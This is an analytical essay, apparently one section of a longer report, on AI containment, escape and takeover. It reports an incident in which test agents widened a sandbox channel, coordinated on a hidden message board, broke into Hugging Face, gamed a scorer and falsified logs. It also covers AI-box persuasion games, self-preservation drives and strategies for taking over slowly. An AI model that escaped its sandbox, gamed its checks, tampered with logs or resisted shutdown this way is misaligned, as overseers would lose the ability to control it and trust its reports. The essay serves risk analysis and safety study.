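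A contained AI could gain more access to the outside world by persuading the people in charge to grant it, or by exploiting weaknesses in the computers around it.

### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky has long argued that people are the weak point in containment, because a superintelligence could talk its guards into releasing it. In 2002 he began testing this with a game called the AI-box experiment, in which one player acts as the AI and the other as a gatekeeper who decides whether to let it out. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games and offered the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if they kept it in. The only rules were secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky (2002) reported in a mailing-list post, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, that both gatekeepers let him out, the second after about four hours. He then wrote fuller rules, which forbid the AI player to offer the gatekeeper money.

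People later offered Yudkowsky stakes of thousands of dollars. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he says that he played three more games, after making sure his opponents could afford to lose. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

Nobody outside the games knows what he said. He has revealed only that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way". In another 2002 post, he explained that people who read the conversations would tell themselves the arguments would never have worked on them.

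People kept telling Yudkowsky they couldn't imagine anything an AI could say that would make them release it, and he only wanted to show that they were wrong. A single win is enough for that, if the gatekeeper played seriously. Yudkowsky is also only human, so a superintelligence should do better.

But the games show almost nothing about how often such persuasion would work. If they had been five equal trials with randomly chosen gatekeepers, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But the gatekeepers volunteered, and the stakes varied. Both losses came in the games with more money at stake, which suggests people can refuse if they badly want to, but there were only three such games. The money also made the games less realistic, because a real guard might be punished for releasing the AI but might also believe that releasing it would cure a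 disease or make the company rich.

The secrecy makes the results even harder to interpret. Hal, a participant in the same email discussion, pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how firmly the gatekeepers had wanted to keep the AI in. Hal suggested letting other people publicly question the gatekeeper before the game and offer reasons to refuse. Yudkowsky could have allowed this without revealing anything about his methods.

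### Why a guard might hold out

The simplest objection is that a guard can say no. One commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a game that the AI player lost, would decide beforehand to answer every offer with the same polite refusal. Another would tell a real AI that its argument sounded plausible, then think about it overnight and consult other smart people. The game doesn't allow that, but a real company could require it. A participant in *AI in a box*, a 2011 forum discussion, proposed a group of gatekeepers with fiercely opposed beliefs who would all have to agree to release the AI, so that no single appeal would work on everyone.

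These are sensible precautions, and the role-plays provide no evidence against them. They work best if the guard's only job is to refuse. But somebody who supervises a useful AI has to approve requests routinely, for programs it has written, experiments it proposes and files it needs. Such an AI would never have to ask to be released, because it could ask for one more permission that looked like all the others. Nobody would call a committee together to review that request.

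### What experiments on persuasion found

Researchers have since tested AI persuasion on a much larger scale. *How do AI models persuade?* describes three experiments by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities, which tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who are unusually good at persuading.

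Participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. On average, they moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved them by a further 4.6 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI, it still moved opinions by 4.1 points more than they did. None of the 275 people tested, including members of the public, did better than the AI's average.

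AI could also persuade people to give money. Professional fundraisers and an AI each asked participants to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' firm had collected money for seven years. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the experiments, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. A company could therefore limit how much and how fast its AI can write to its guards, but the guards would still face something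 like a champion debater.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an AI that wants a permission needs to persuade the guard only once, so the drop is less reassuring for containment than it might be for elections.

The bigger difficulty is that the participants had no reason to resist. They lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy in an online study, whereas a guard would have to break a rule and might lose a job. The experiments show that AI can out-argue experts by text, which makes Yudkowsky's claim about guards more plausible, but they did not test that claim. A direct test would let employees decide whether to grant a real permission, fine them for granting it wrongly, have an AI ask them for it, and publish the conversations.

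### Several barriers at once

Persuasion is only one way out, and the 2011 participant who proposed a group of gatekeepers thought an AI that escaped would more likely do so without anyone's help. Computer security is therefore at least as important as the gatekeepers.

*How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, a forum post, argues that ordinary security would be enough for a while. Its author expects the first human-level AIs to be far from able to improve themselves explosively, so people would have several years to study them. Each AI would run in isolation, and people would approve every input and perhaps allow no output. The system would freeze if its code changed too quickly, and researchers would set traps to test whether it misbehaved when given the chance. What they learnt would help them contain the next, stronger AI. A commenter adds that people learnt to use electricity, aeroplanes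 and nuclear power through similar experiments, with backups in case one protection failed.

Another commenter would rather leave out dangerous parts than add protections. A nuclear power station can't explode like an atomic bomb, mainly because it doesn't contain the parts that make a bomb explode. Similarly, an AI whose computer has no connection to a laboratory can't misuse the laboratory. This is good advice for an AI with one limited job, but it is less useful for an AI that designs brains, which may need the laboratory to do its work.

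Layered barriers are powerful if they fail independently. If each of three barriers stops nine attempts out of ten, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. But an AI company can run many copies at once, and with 1,200 separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. The chance is even higher if the barriers share a weakness, because whatever gets an AI past one may get it past the others.

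The forum post also assumes a well-funded government project that treats safety as central. The most capable AI has instead come from competing companies. By 2026, people could see how one of them contained its own models.

### The Hugging Face incident

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI was running in July 2026 to measure how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents from communicating with one another. But agents often need standard software packages to do their work, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that supplied these packages and could reach the internet.

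This service was a narrow channel that existed because it was useful. The agents widened it, using it first to leave messages for each other and then to reach the internet. Finally, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

The table follows OpenAI's account, with the date on which Hugging Face cut off access taken from the outside investigation described below it.

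| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for others during a training run | |
| Late May | One reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Heavy use by agents made the package service fail | Security staff closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service |
| 8 July | They regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI had restarted the tests |
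| 10–13 July | They found login credentials that users had exposed online and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 13–19 July | They took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | | OpenAI received an alert, began stopping the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and announced it |

OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI, examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack and in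 the hours before it, over 90% soon took part. They recognized that the attack was outside their task. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it, and not to steal answers. Each task required an agent to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof, but mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the code without doing the task. They then read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the code. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

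The investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read records far too long for people. They could not run the main model themselves, and OpenAI chose the period they examined. However, OpenAI gave them the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, much more than outsiders usually see.

### What the incident changes

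The incident is strong evidence that an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to widen a channel. The model that did most of the damage was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol itself played a smaller part. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, Sol had failed at open-ended research, which an AI would have to be good at to design brains. So the ability to defeat computer security seems to be developing before the ability to do original science, and we can find out whether premise 5 holds before an AI can design mouse brains.

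OpenAI had told these agents to hack something, so a skeptic can reasonably object that they only went after the wrong target, and that an AI that designs brains would have no such instruction. But the behaviour began earlier, in training. One agent, asked to recreate a software package, found a flaw that let it copy the original, and received a high score. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common as training went on, and thinks that rewarding it may have encouraged similar behaviour later.

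The number of agents also mattered. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But agents also interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

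The agents did not need to persuade any person. One suggested politely emailing the owner of a data set to ask for access, but another vetoed the idea. They did persuade each other, as when one agent hesitated because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. This is a warning for companies that want AI to guard AI, because an AI guard may be easier to persuade than a person.

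### Barriers that were missing and barriers that failed

OpenAI ran these tests without several protections that it applies to the models it sells, including instructions that discourage misbehaviour and an automatic reviewer for risky actions, to measure what the models could do. When it later tried the same kind of test with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise its systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had software that checks the models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI says the current version of this software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

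Another barrier was badly designed. OpenAI wanted to keep the agents apart but connected them all to a package service that, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, does not isolate its users from each other. The service was also connected to the internet, so it was a weak point in two barriers.

The agents broke through other defences outright. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws in the package service. They got through the rebuilt service on the day it was ready. They also found unknown flaws in Hugging Face's defences, although the exposed credentials had helped them get started.

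Defenders of containment can find some reassurance in this list, because the easiest missing barrier to add would probably have prevented the worst of the attack. But OpenAI made that judgement after the incident, when it had already used what it learnt to improve its monitoring, and it is easier to catch a kind of behaviour after seeing it once. If a company also ran a hundred times as many agents, a hundredfold reduction in the rate of break-ins would leave it with about as many break-ins as before.

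The Hugging Face breach gave less support to the hope that early failures will give warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs or did not act on them. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first known case of forbidden internet access and the alert of 19 July. An OpenAI team had noticed the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the failure of the package service in July did not know that the agents had a message board. They treated the failure as an ordinary security problem, repaired it and let the tests continue.

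Hugging Face was the first to stop the attack, cutting the agents off six days before OpenAI's alert. Many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July for reasons the outside investigators couldn't establish. In Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI learnt it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

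People did find and stop the agents, and OpenAI's account does not describe any copy of the model running outside the company's control. Once OpenAI understood the warning, it delayed its largest training runs. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Containment failed in this case, but the company had time to recover and improve it.

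They may have less time if an AI learns to hide what it has done. At least a fifth of the agents in the records that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in altering the logs of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify part of them. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, and the agents said they aimed to fool the scorer, not people. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed better ones. They learnt much of this from the agents' written reasoning, which the agents made no apparent effort to disguise.

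## Whether an escaped system could do without people

The agents that broke into Hugging Face got out of their sandbox, but every computer they reached still depended on people for electricity and repairs. The sixth premise is that an escaped AI could eventually manage without these people. An AI that killed everyone before then would soon lose power, so how quickly an escape could threaten human survival depends largely on how soon the AI could manage without people.

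### What an AI would have to replace

Cotra, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after everyone on Earth suddenly died. Such a population would need robots to maintain its power stations and data centres. To grow, it would also have to mine very pure quartz, make the quartz into silicon wafers and then chips, and build data centres and power stations for the new chips.

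| What the AI needs | How long it would last without people | What makes it slow to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from the grid | Probably days or weeks | Power stations need fuel, repairs and spare parts, and take years to build |
| AI chips | About five to seven years | A chip factory costs $20–40 billion and relies on a few specialized suppliers |
| Robots | Days to years, depending on the design | They need motors, gears and factories of their own |
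| Raw materials | Until stocks run out | Mines are scattered around the world and need workers on site |

The chip lifetime comes from an AI Impacts post, though chips might last for decades if the AI kept them cool and clean. The factory cost comes from *Silicon Leash* by the blogger dnhkng, who expects even a superintelligence to depend on human chip makers for at least 10 to 20 years.

The hardest thing to replace may be knowledge that nobody has written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, discuss what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers each know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong.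 Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She also thinks a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest from textbooks and trial and error.

An AI would not have to copy the human chip industry. Companies design chip factories to make huge numbers of chips cheaply, but an AI with no competitors could accept slower machines that are easier to build. For instance, it could draw circuits with beams of electrons instead of printing them with extreme ultraviolet light. Because these machines are slow, it would need enormous numbers of them, and robots to build them. Designing mouse brains successfully would be little evidence that an AI could do any of this, unless it had also used robots to run the laboratory.

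### The case that an AI would doom itself

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself too. The AI might believe it could run the grid and the chip factories, but it couldn't be confident without practice. People would notice the practice, since it is much easier to find out whether an AI is making semiconductors than whether it is lying about its goals.

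Even if the AI is willing to practise, it is vulnerable until it has finished. Without molecular machines as a shortcut, it needs robots that build more robots, perhaps on the scale of today's world economy. In the meantime, governments could bomb its data centres or cut off their power. An AI that runs on the grid couldn't keep running through a long power cut, though many people would survive one.

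It is also unclear why a conflict with people would help the AI. If it escapes from one computer, it ends up on others that people also own, most of which are too weak to run it well. People are the most capable physical workers available, and they will maintain hardware for anyone who pays. An AI with almost any goal might therefore achieve more by being useful to people than by fighting them.

Together, these objections make it very unlikely that an AI that wants to survive and has no molecular machines would kill everyone within days of escaping. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not care about dooming itself, but adds that it would also have less reason to seek power. The objections are weaker against a slow takeover, in which people build the infrastructure themselves and don't regard the AI as an enemy.

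### Getting people to build it

An AI could pay people, persuade them, or do useful work for them while they build what it needs. AI Impacts doubts that this would be easy, because the AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, and they are spread across the world. That would be a serious obstacle if they all had to agree to a takeover, but they would only have to keep doing their jobs. Engineers at chip factories in Taiwan, for example, already help keep AI running, and no AI had to persuade them to do it.

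An AI that means to get rid of people could also wait until it no longer needs them. It has good reason to cooperate until then, so its good behaviour would tell us little about what it would do afterwards. A commenter on the AI Impacts post agrees that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but thinks the interesting question is how many. The commenter also says the post overstates the problems because it never tries to solve them from the AI's point of view.

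Waiting is risky, however, because companies often replace their models, and an AI that does nothing for five years may no longer be running. To make waiting worthwhile, it would need a secure copy of itself or successors with similar goals.

A less patient AI might try to live on what people had left behind. Rooftop solar panels last 25 to 30 years and can work without the grid if they are rewired. An AI with one panel, one chip and a couple of robots could collect more of each, run more copies of itself and build more robots from scrap. This answers the objection that the AI would lose power within weeks, but only for a small AI. A typical roof supplies about a kilowatt on average, so a 100-megawatt data centre would need the panels from about 100,000 houses, plus batteries for the night. The first few robots would also wear out, and any replacements they built from car parts would probably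 be worse. A careful AI would rather wait until it had thousands of robots.

### How quickly people could automate the economy

The AI may not need a plan for any of this, because people have their own reasons to automate the infrastructure. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Binder adds that if one US state banned such robots, the factories would move to another state.

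To estimate how fast an automated economy could grow, Binder uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much aluminium goes into aircraft. He replaces the workers with robots and chips and calculates the fastest growth the economy could achieve by using its output to build more capacity. Assuming no new technology, physical output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if the economy reinvested only half its output.

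Today's economy has few robots, so reaching that speed would take several years. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Limited electricity would therefore hold back both the AI and the people building for it. Politics could slow construction further, as when local opposition stopped data-centre projects in early 2026.

Binder thinks the economy could still grow greatly if some tasks were hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of people. This is a good reply to the claim that a few such tasks would stop growth. But an economy that grew this way would still depend on people, so fast growth alone would not make an AI independent.

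Binder's calculation assumes that AI that can do every remote job can also operate machinery. He argues that hardware is not the bottleneck, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. Lee thinks hardware is a large part of the problem.

### Robots in 2026

Companies shipped over 22,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use. Only 12.8% went to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics, or about 3,900 robots in total. Most of the rest went to entertainment (33.6%), research and the production of training data (27%), and guiding visitors (19%).

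WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports that another research firm counted about 19,100 robots in the same period and classed over 70% of them as industrial or commercial. "Commercial" may include robots that greet visitors, which would explain much of the difference. Shipments rose to more than 16,000 in the third quarter, but IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) says most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places. In factories and warehouses, companies were still testing whether the robots were useful.

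Reliability is one reason. A factory whose equipment works 99% of the time loses about five hours a month, and stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Many factories therefore want 99.99%, which would cut the loss to about three minutes. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, the robot maker Agility says it has reached this level in some applications, but not with a robot that does many different jobs.

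If humanoid robots became good enough, factories could make far more of them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, find that the scarcest parts are precision gears for the joints, with enough supply at present for about 500,000 robots a year. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. They think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

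*How quickly could robots scale up* assumes that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. A commenter on it guesses that a superintelligence would raise production to a billion robots a year within about a year. That would take 2,000 times today's supply of gears, and the factories to make them. A superintelligence could simplify the designs, but construction could still take much of the first year.

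The number of working robots also depends on how long each one lasts. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If companies made 5 million robots a year and each lasted a week, only about 100,000 would be working at any time. If each lasted ten years, there could eventually be 50 million. Repairs would make the difference smaller, but people or machines would have to do them.

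Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the limit is mostly their ability to think, which is improving fast. Lee emphasizes touch, durability and repair costs, and recalls a delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still hasn't. In 2026, production is growing about as fast as Cotra would hope, but few of the robots do the work she is forecasting, so the figures don't settle the disagreement. A yearly record of robots' hands, prices and working lives would be better evidence.

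### Control before independence

An AI could take control while people still kept it running. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI no more capable than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. He assumed that the AI could do whatever a person could do remotely from a computer and, for the sake of argument, that its copies would work together against people.

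Karnofsky estimates how many copies the computers that trained the AI could run. His figures date from 2022 and are for an AI developed around 2036. Training takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and 10,000 times the number of agents on Anthropic's busiest research platform in August 2026. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and make their own software more efficient, which could raise their number to billions.

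The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing it takes to train the system and to run each copy. If running a copy took ten times as much computing and training took the same amount, there would be 30 million copies. If instead training took only 10²⁷ calculations, there would be 300,000. So if somebody finds a way to train human-level AI with less computing, it might arrive sooner but with fewer copies at first. Karnofsky took both inputs from a report by Cotra and chose values that assume an early arrival. He says her central values would give an even larger number of copies.

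Karnofsky doubts that people could stop the AIs for long by switching off servers. The AIs could recruit people to rent computers for them, or secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do their jobs. They could then build up money and weapons until governments hesitated to attack them, as governments do with many small countries today. To show that AIs could be dangerous without bodies, Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

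Karnofsky's comparison of AI copies to people on another planet works for research, hacking and persuasion, but those people would have their own food and power. Three hundred million AI copies would need vast data centres on Earth, and far fewer could run hidden on a small part of that hardware. His argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that AI could gain control than to the claim that it could do without people. Cotra also thinks AI could plausibly control the world while people still did key physical tasks. If so, AI could take over before robots were able to do those tasks, but it would need some people alive until then.

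### Rival AI systems

A slow takeover also gives other developers time to build their own AIs. Some skeptics expect many of these AIs to defend people, since companies will give the most computers and money to the AIs that serve them best. These AIs could fix software vulnerabilities, look for hidden data centres, or warn a government about another AI's plans.

It is reasonable to hope that other AIs would keep an escaped one in check if they have the goals their developers intended. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between AIs doesn't help people if the AIs' goals generally differ from people's and they are willing to coordinate. The relevant comparison would then be between the combined resources of the AIs and those of people. Misaligned AIs would restrain each other only while they gained more from competing than from joining forces.

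But misaligned AIs might not agree with each other either. To cooperate, they would have to divide the gains and trust each other to keep the agreement, even though any of them might do better by informing on the rest. Copies of one model would probably cooperate more easily than models from competing companies. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence of this, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together without permission.

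There is no comparable evidence about AIs from rival companies. Developers could get some by putting several companies' models in a simulated network, giving some of them a reason to break the rules, and counting how often the others reported violations. The results would be less reliable if the models could tell they were in a test.

### Protection or only time

People have leverage over an AI as long as it depends on them. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to sustain itself, including self-repair and the supply of spare parts. Yamakawa suggests that people might deliberately delay these technologies to keep their leverage, but warns that an AI that wanted to survive might treat the delay as a reason for conflict. His estimate that full independence could take more than a century is weak evidence, because he got it by asking language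 models to rate how difficult each technology was.

Delaying automation would be hard to organize, because each company that automates a factory keeps the profit while everyone shares the loss of leverage over AI. People would also come to depend on AI. If hospitals, power stations and food deliveries relied on it, switching it off would hurt people badly, so a threat to do so would become less believable well before AI could manage without people.

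The protection also shrinks as AI needs fewer people. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AI running. Lee can imagine an AI directing workers through cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks it would still need tens of millions because the work is so spread out. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra thinks the number could fall to thousands, with robots doing most of the work. An AI would then need only a small group of willing or coerced people. She would like somebody to map the whole supply chain behind AI, count the people it can't run without, and track how that number changes.

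## Why such a system would act against people

An AI that could manage without people would still be harmless if it had no reason to hurt them. The first six premises concern what an AI could do, and ability alone rarely leads to harm. Any airline pilot could crash a plane, for example, but almost none do. The seventh premise is that the AI would have a reason to hurt people, because it would be misaligned and they would be in its way.

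### Different goals, similar means

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which implies that careful design might prevent them.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's website, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

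Other considerations can outweigh this reason. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but thinks there is a 5% chance that its owners will unplug it before it wins any. If it does nothing, it can expect to win 950 games on average. Disabling the switch would raise that to 1,000 if nobody could notice. But if there were a 10% chance that the owners would catch the robot and unplug it, disabling the switch would lower the average to 900, and the robot would do better to leave it alone. A system that behaves well because it might get caught may behave differently once it is capable enough to avoid detection.

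*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out the two premises that people now usually cite. The first is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence can in principle serve more or less any final goal (a goal an agent pursues for its own sake). Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could use this skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

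Bostrom argues that an AI could be superb at planning and still have terrible goals, even if moral truths exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them, because it could lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. This is a persuasive reply to the common objection that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover what is morally right and act accordingly. But it shows only that an intelligent AI with terrible goals is possible, not that developers are likely to build one.

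Bostrom also thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That guess fits an AI whose programmers write its goal into the code. Developers now train models on human writing and then reward the behaviour they like, so they would have to do extra work to get a model that talks only about pi. Getting a model to talk about human welfare is much easier than finding out whether it cares about it.

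Bostrom's second premise is the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal in the future if it still exists then and still has the same goal. More intelligence, better technology, and more matter and energy would usually help too. AIs with many different final goals would therefore share these instrumental goals.

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions exceptions, such as an AI whose growth is limited by its goal of using as few resources as possible. Bostrom adds that an agent may not find it worth acquiring resources if it lacks the technology to do so easily, and that powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. His argument therefore applies best to a superintelligence without serious opponents, and less well to an AI that has just escaped and still depends on the electricity grid.

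In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the second premise with decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. He imagined giving an agent random desires and asked which choices would then tend to be rational. He found a tendency to preserve one's desires, leave less to chance and keep more options open, but no general tendency to acquire resources or to survive. He concluded that this gives at most weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

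Gallow's result counts against the claim that almost any goal would make an AI seek power. It is less reassuring about the goals that companies will give AI, because those are not random. Customers pay for tasks such as building something, finding something out or getting something done, and survival and resources would help an AI with most such tasks.

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects more bluntly that a program's goal means nothing outside the space of possibilities the program searches. This is a good reason not to fear a narrow system such as a chess program. But an agent that can run commands on a computer has a much larger space to search, which may include the computer that is supposed to contain it.

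### The danger in the plan

Omohundro and Bostrom start from an agent that has a goal. Bensinger thinks the danger is already present in the plans and doesn't depend on anything mysterious about agents or self-awareness. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* describes a thought experiment in which a plan for whole-brain emulation is chosen at random. The plan can include thoughts and written text as well as physical actions, and shorter plans are more likely to be chosen.

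Bensinger expects nearly all the successful plans to be lethal because they would gather resources and remove threats. The resources include the food, water and sunlight that people need, and people are a potential threat because they could build a rival AI with a different plan. Bensinger thinks people find this implausible mainly because they are used to human plans, which are usually weak and reflect human values.

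The weighting makes the conclusion less certain. A plan to invent whole-brain emulation and also take over the world has more steps than a plan that only does the first, so it gets less weight. The extra steps would have to raise the chance of success enough to make up for this. They might for a task far beyond present technology, where simple plans nearly always fail, but probably not for one that a few well-funded laboratories could finish in ten years.

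One commenter compares Bensinger to a hunter-gatherer who hears about modern airlines and assumes that nobody could coordinate so much work without enslaving people and killing anyone who got in the way. Airlines exist, and people mostly became better off while their societies developed them. One reply is that the people who built airlines had human values, so their success is little evidence of what a planner without those values would do. Another commenter suggests comparing people with insects, many of which are dying out because people neither care about them nor think they depend on them.

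The replies are right that the airline example can't settle the question, and they also show that difficulty alone doesn't make a task dangerous. How dangerous a plan is also depends on how the planner treats whatever is in its way.

### An AI asked only for a mouse brain

Suppose the company in the puzzle asks its AI for a design that would run a mouse, and will accept the first one that passes an agreed list of tests. The AI can use the data it already has, one laboratory and a fixed budget, and it must stop after two years. The easiest way to finish is to cooperate with the company, which wants the same thing and will supply the mice. Attacking anyone would risk the project and gain the AI very little.

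Harm becomes more likely if the task has no natural end. If the company asks for the best possible mouse brain, more experiments and more computers to analyse them will always help. At some point the AI could use money or equipment that other people need. If it expects those people to object, it has a reason to hide what it is doing. If it expects the company to cancel the project, it has the same reason as the chess robot to prevent that.

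A modest goal doesn't necessarily solve this. Bostrom considers an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. When it has finished, there is still a tiny chance that it miscounted or that one clip is defective, so it could use more resources to check. It would keep checking indefinitely if doing so had no downside and it had no better use for its resources.

The company could try to prevent this by lowering the AI's score for the resources it uses. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that its design works and could raise this to 99.99% with further tests, a gain of 0.0009. If every million dollars it spends lowers its score by 0.001, the tests are worthwhile only if they cost less than $900,000. But the penalty covers only the costs that the company thought to include, so it would not discourage the AI from using a stolen computer that never appeared in the accounts.

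The company can enforce some limits from outside, such as the budget and access to the laboratory, but these are only as reliable as its containment of the AI. Limits on the AI's own aims are harder to confirm. Bensinger points out that nobody knows how to inspect an AI's internal workings and verify that it is thinking only about a particular room, planning only a certain distance ahead, or representing the intended goal. The company therefore cannot rely on an instruction to stop after two years until somebody can show that the AI has adopted it.

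A limited task still makes a takeover much less likely, because an AI that only misunderstands a small job has little to gain from one. It offers much less protection if training has given the AI some other goal, which the AI could pursue while appearing to work on the mouse project.

### Designing without acting

Another possible limit is to let the AI propose designs while people carry them out. Karnofsky suggested this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his 2012 critique of the organization now called MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no goal that tricking the driver would serve, and the driver is free to ignore it.

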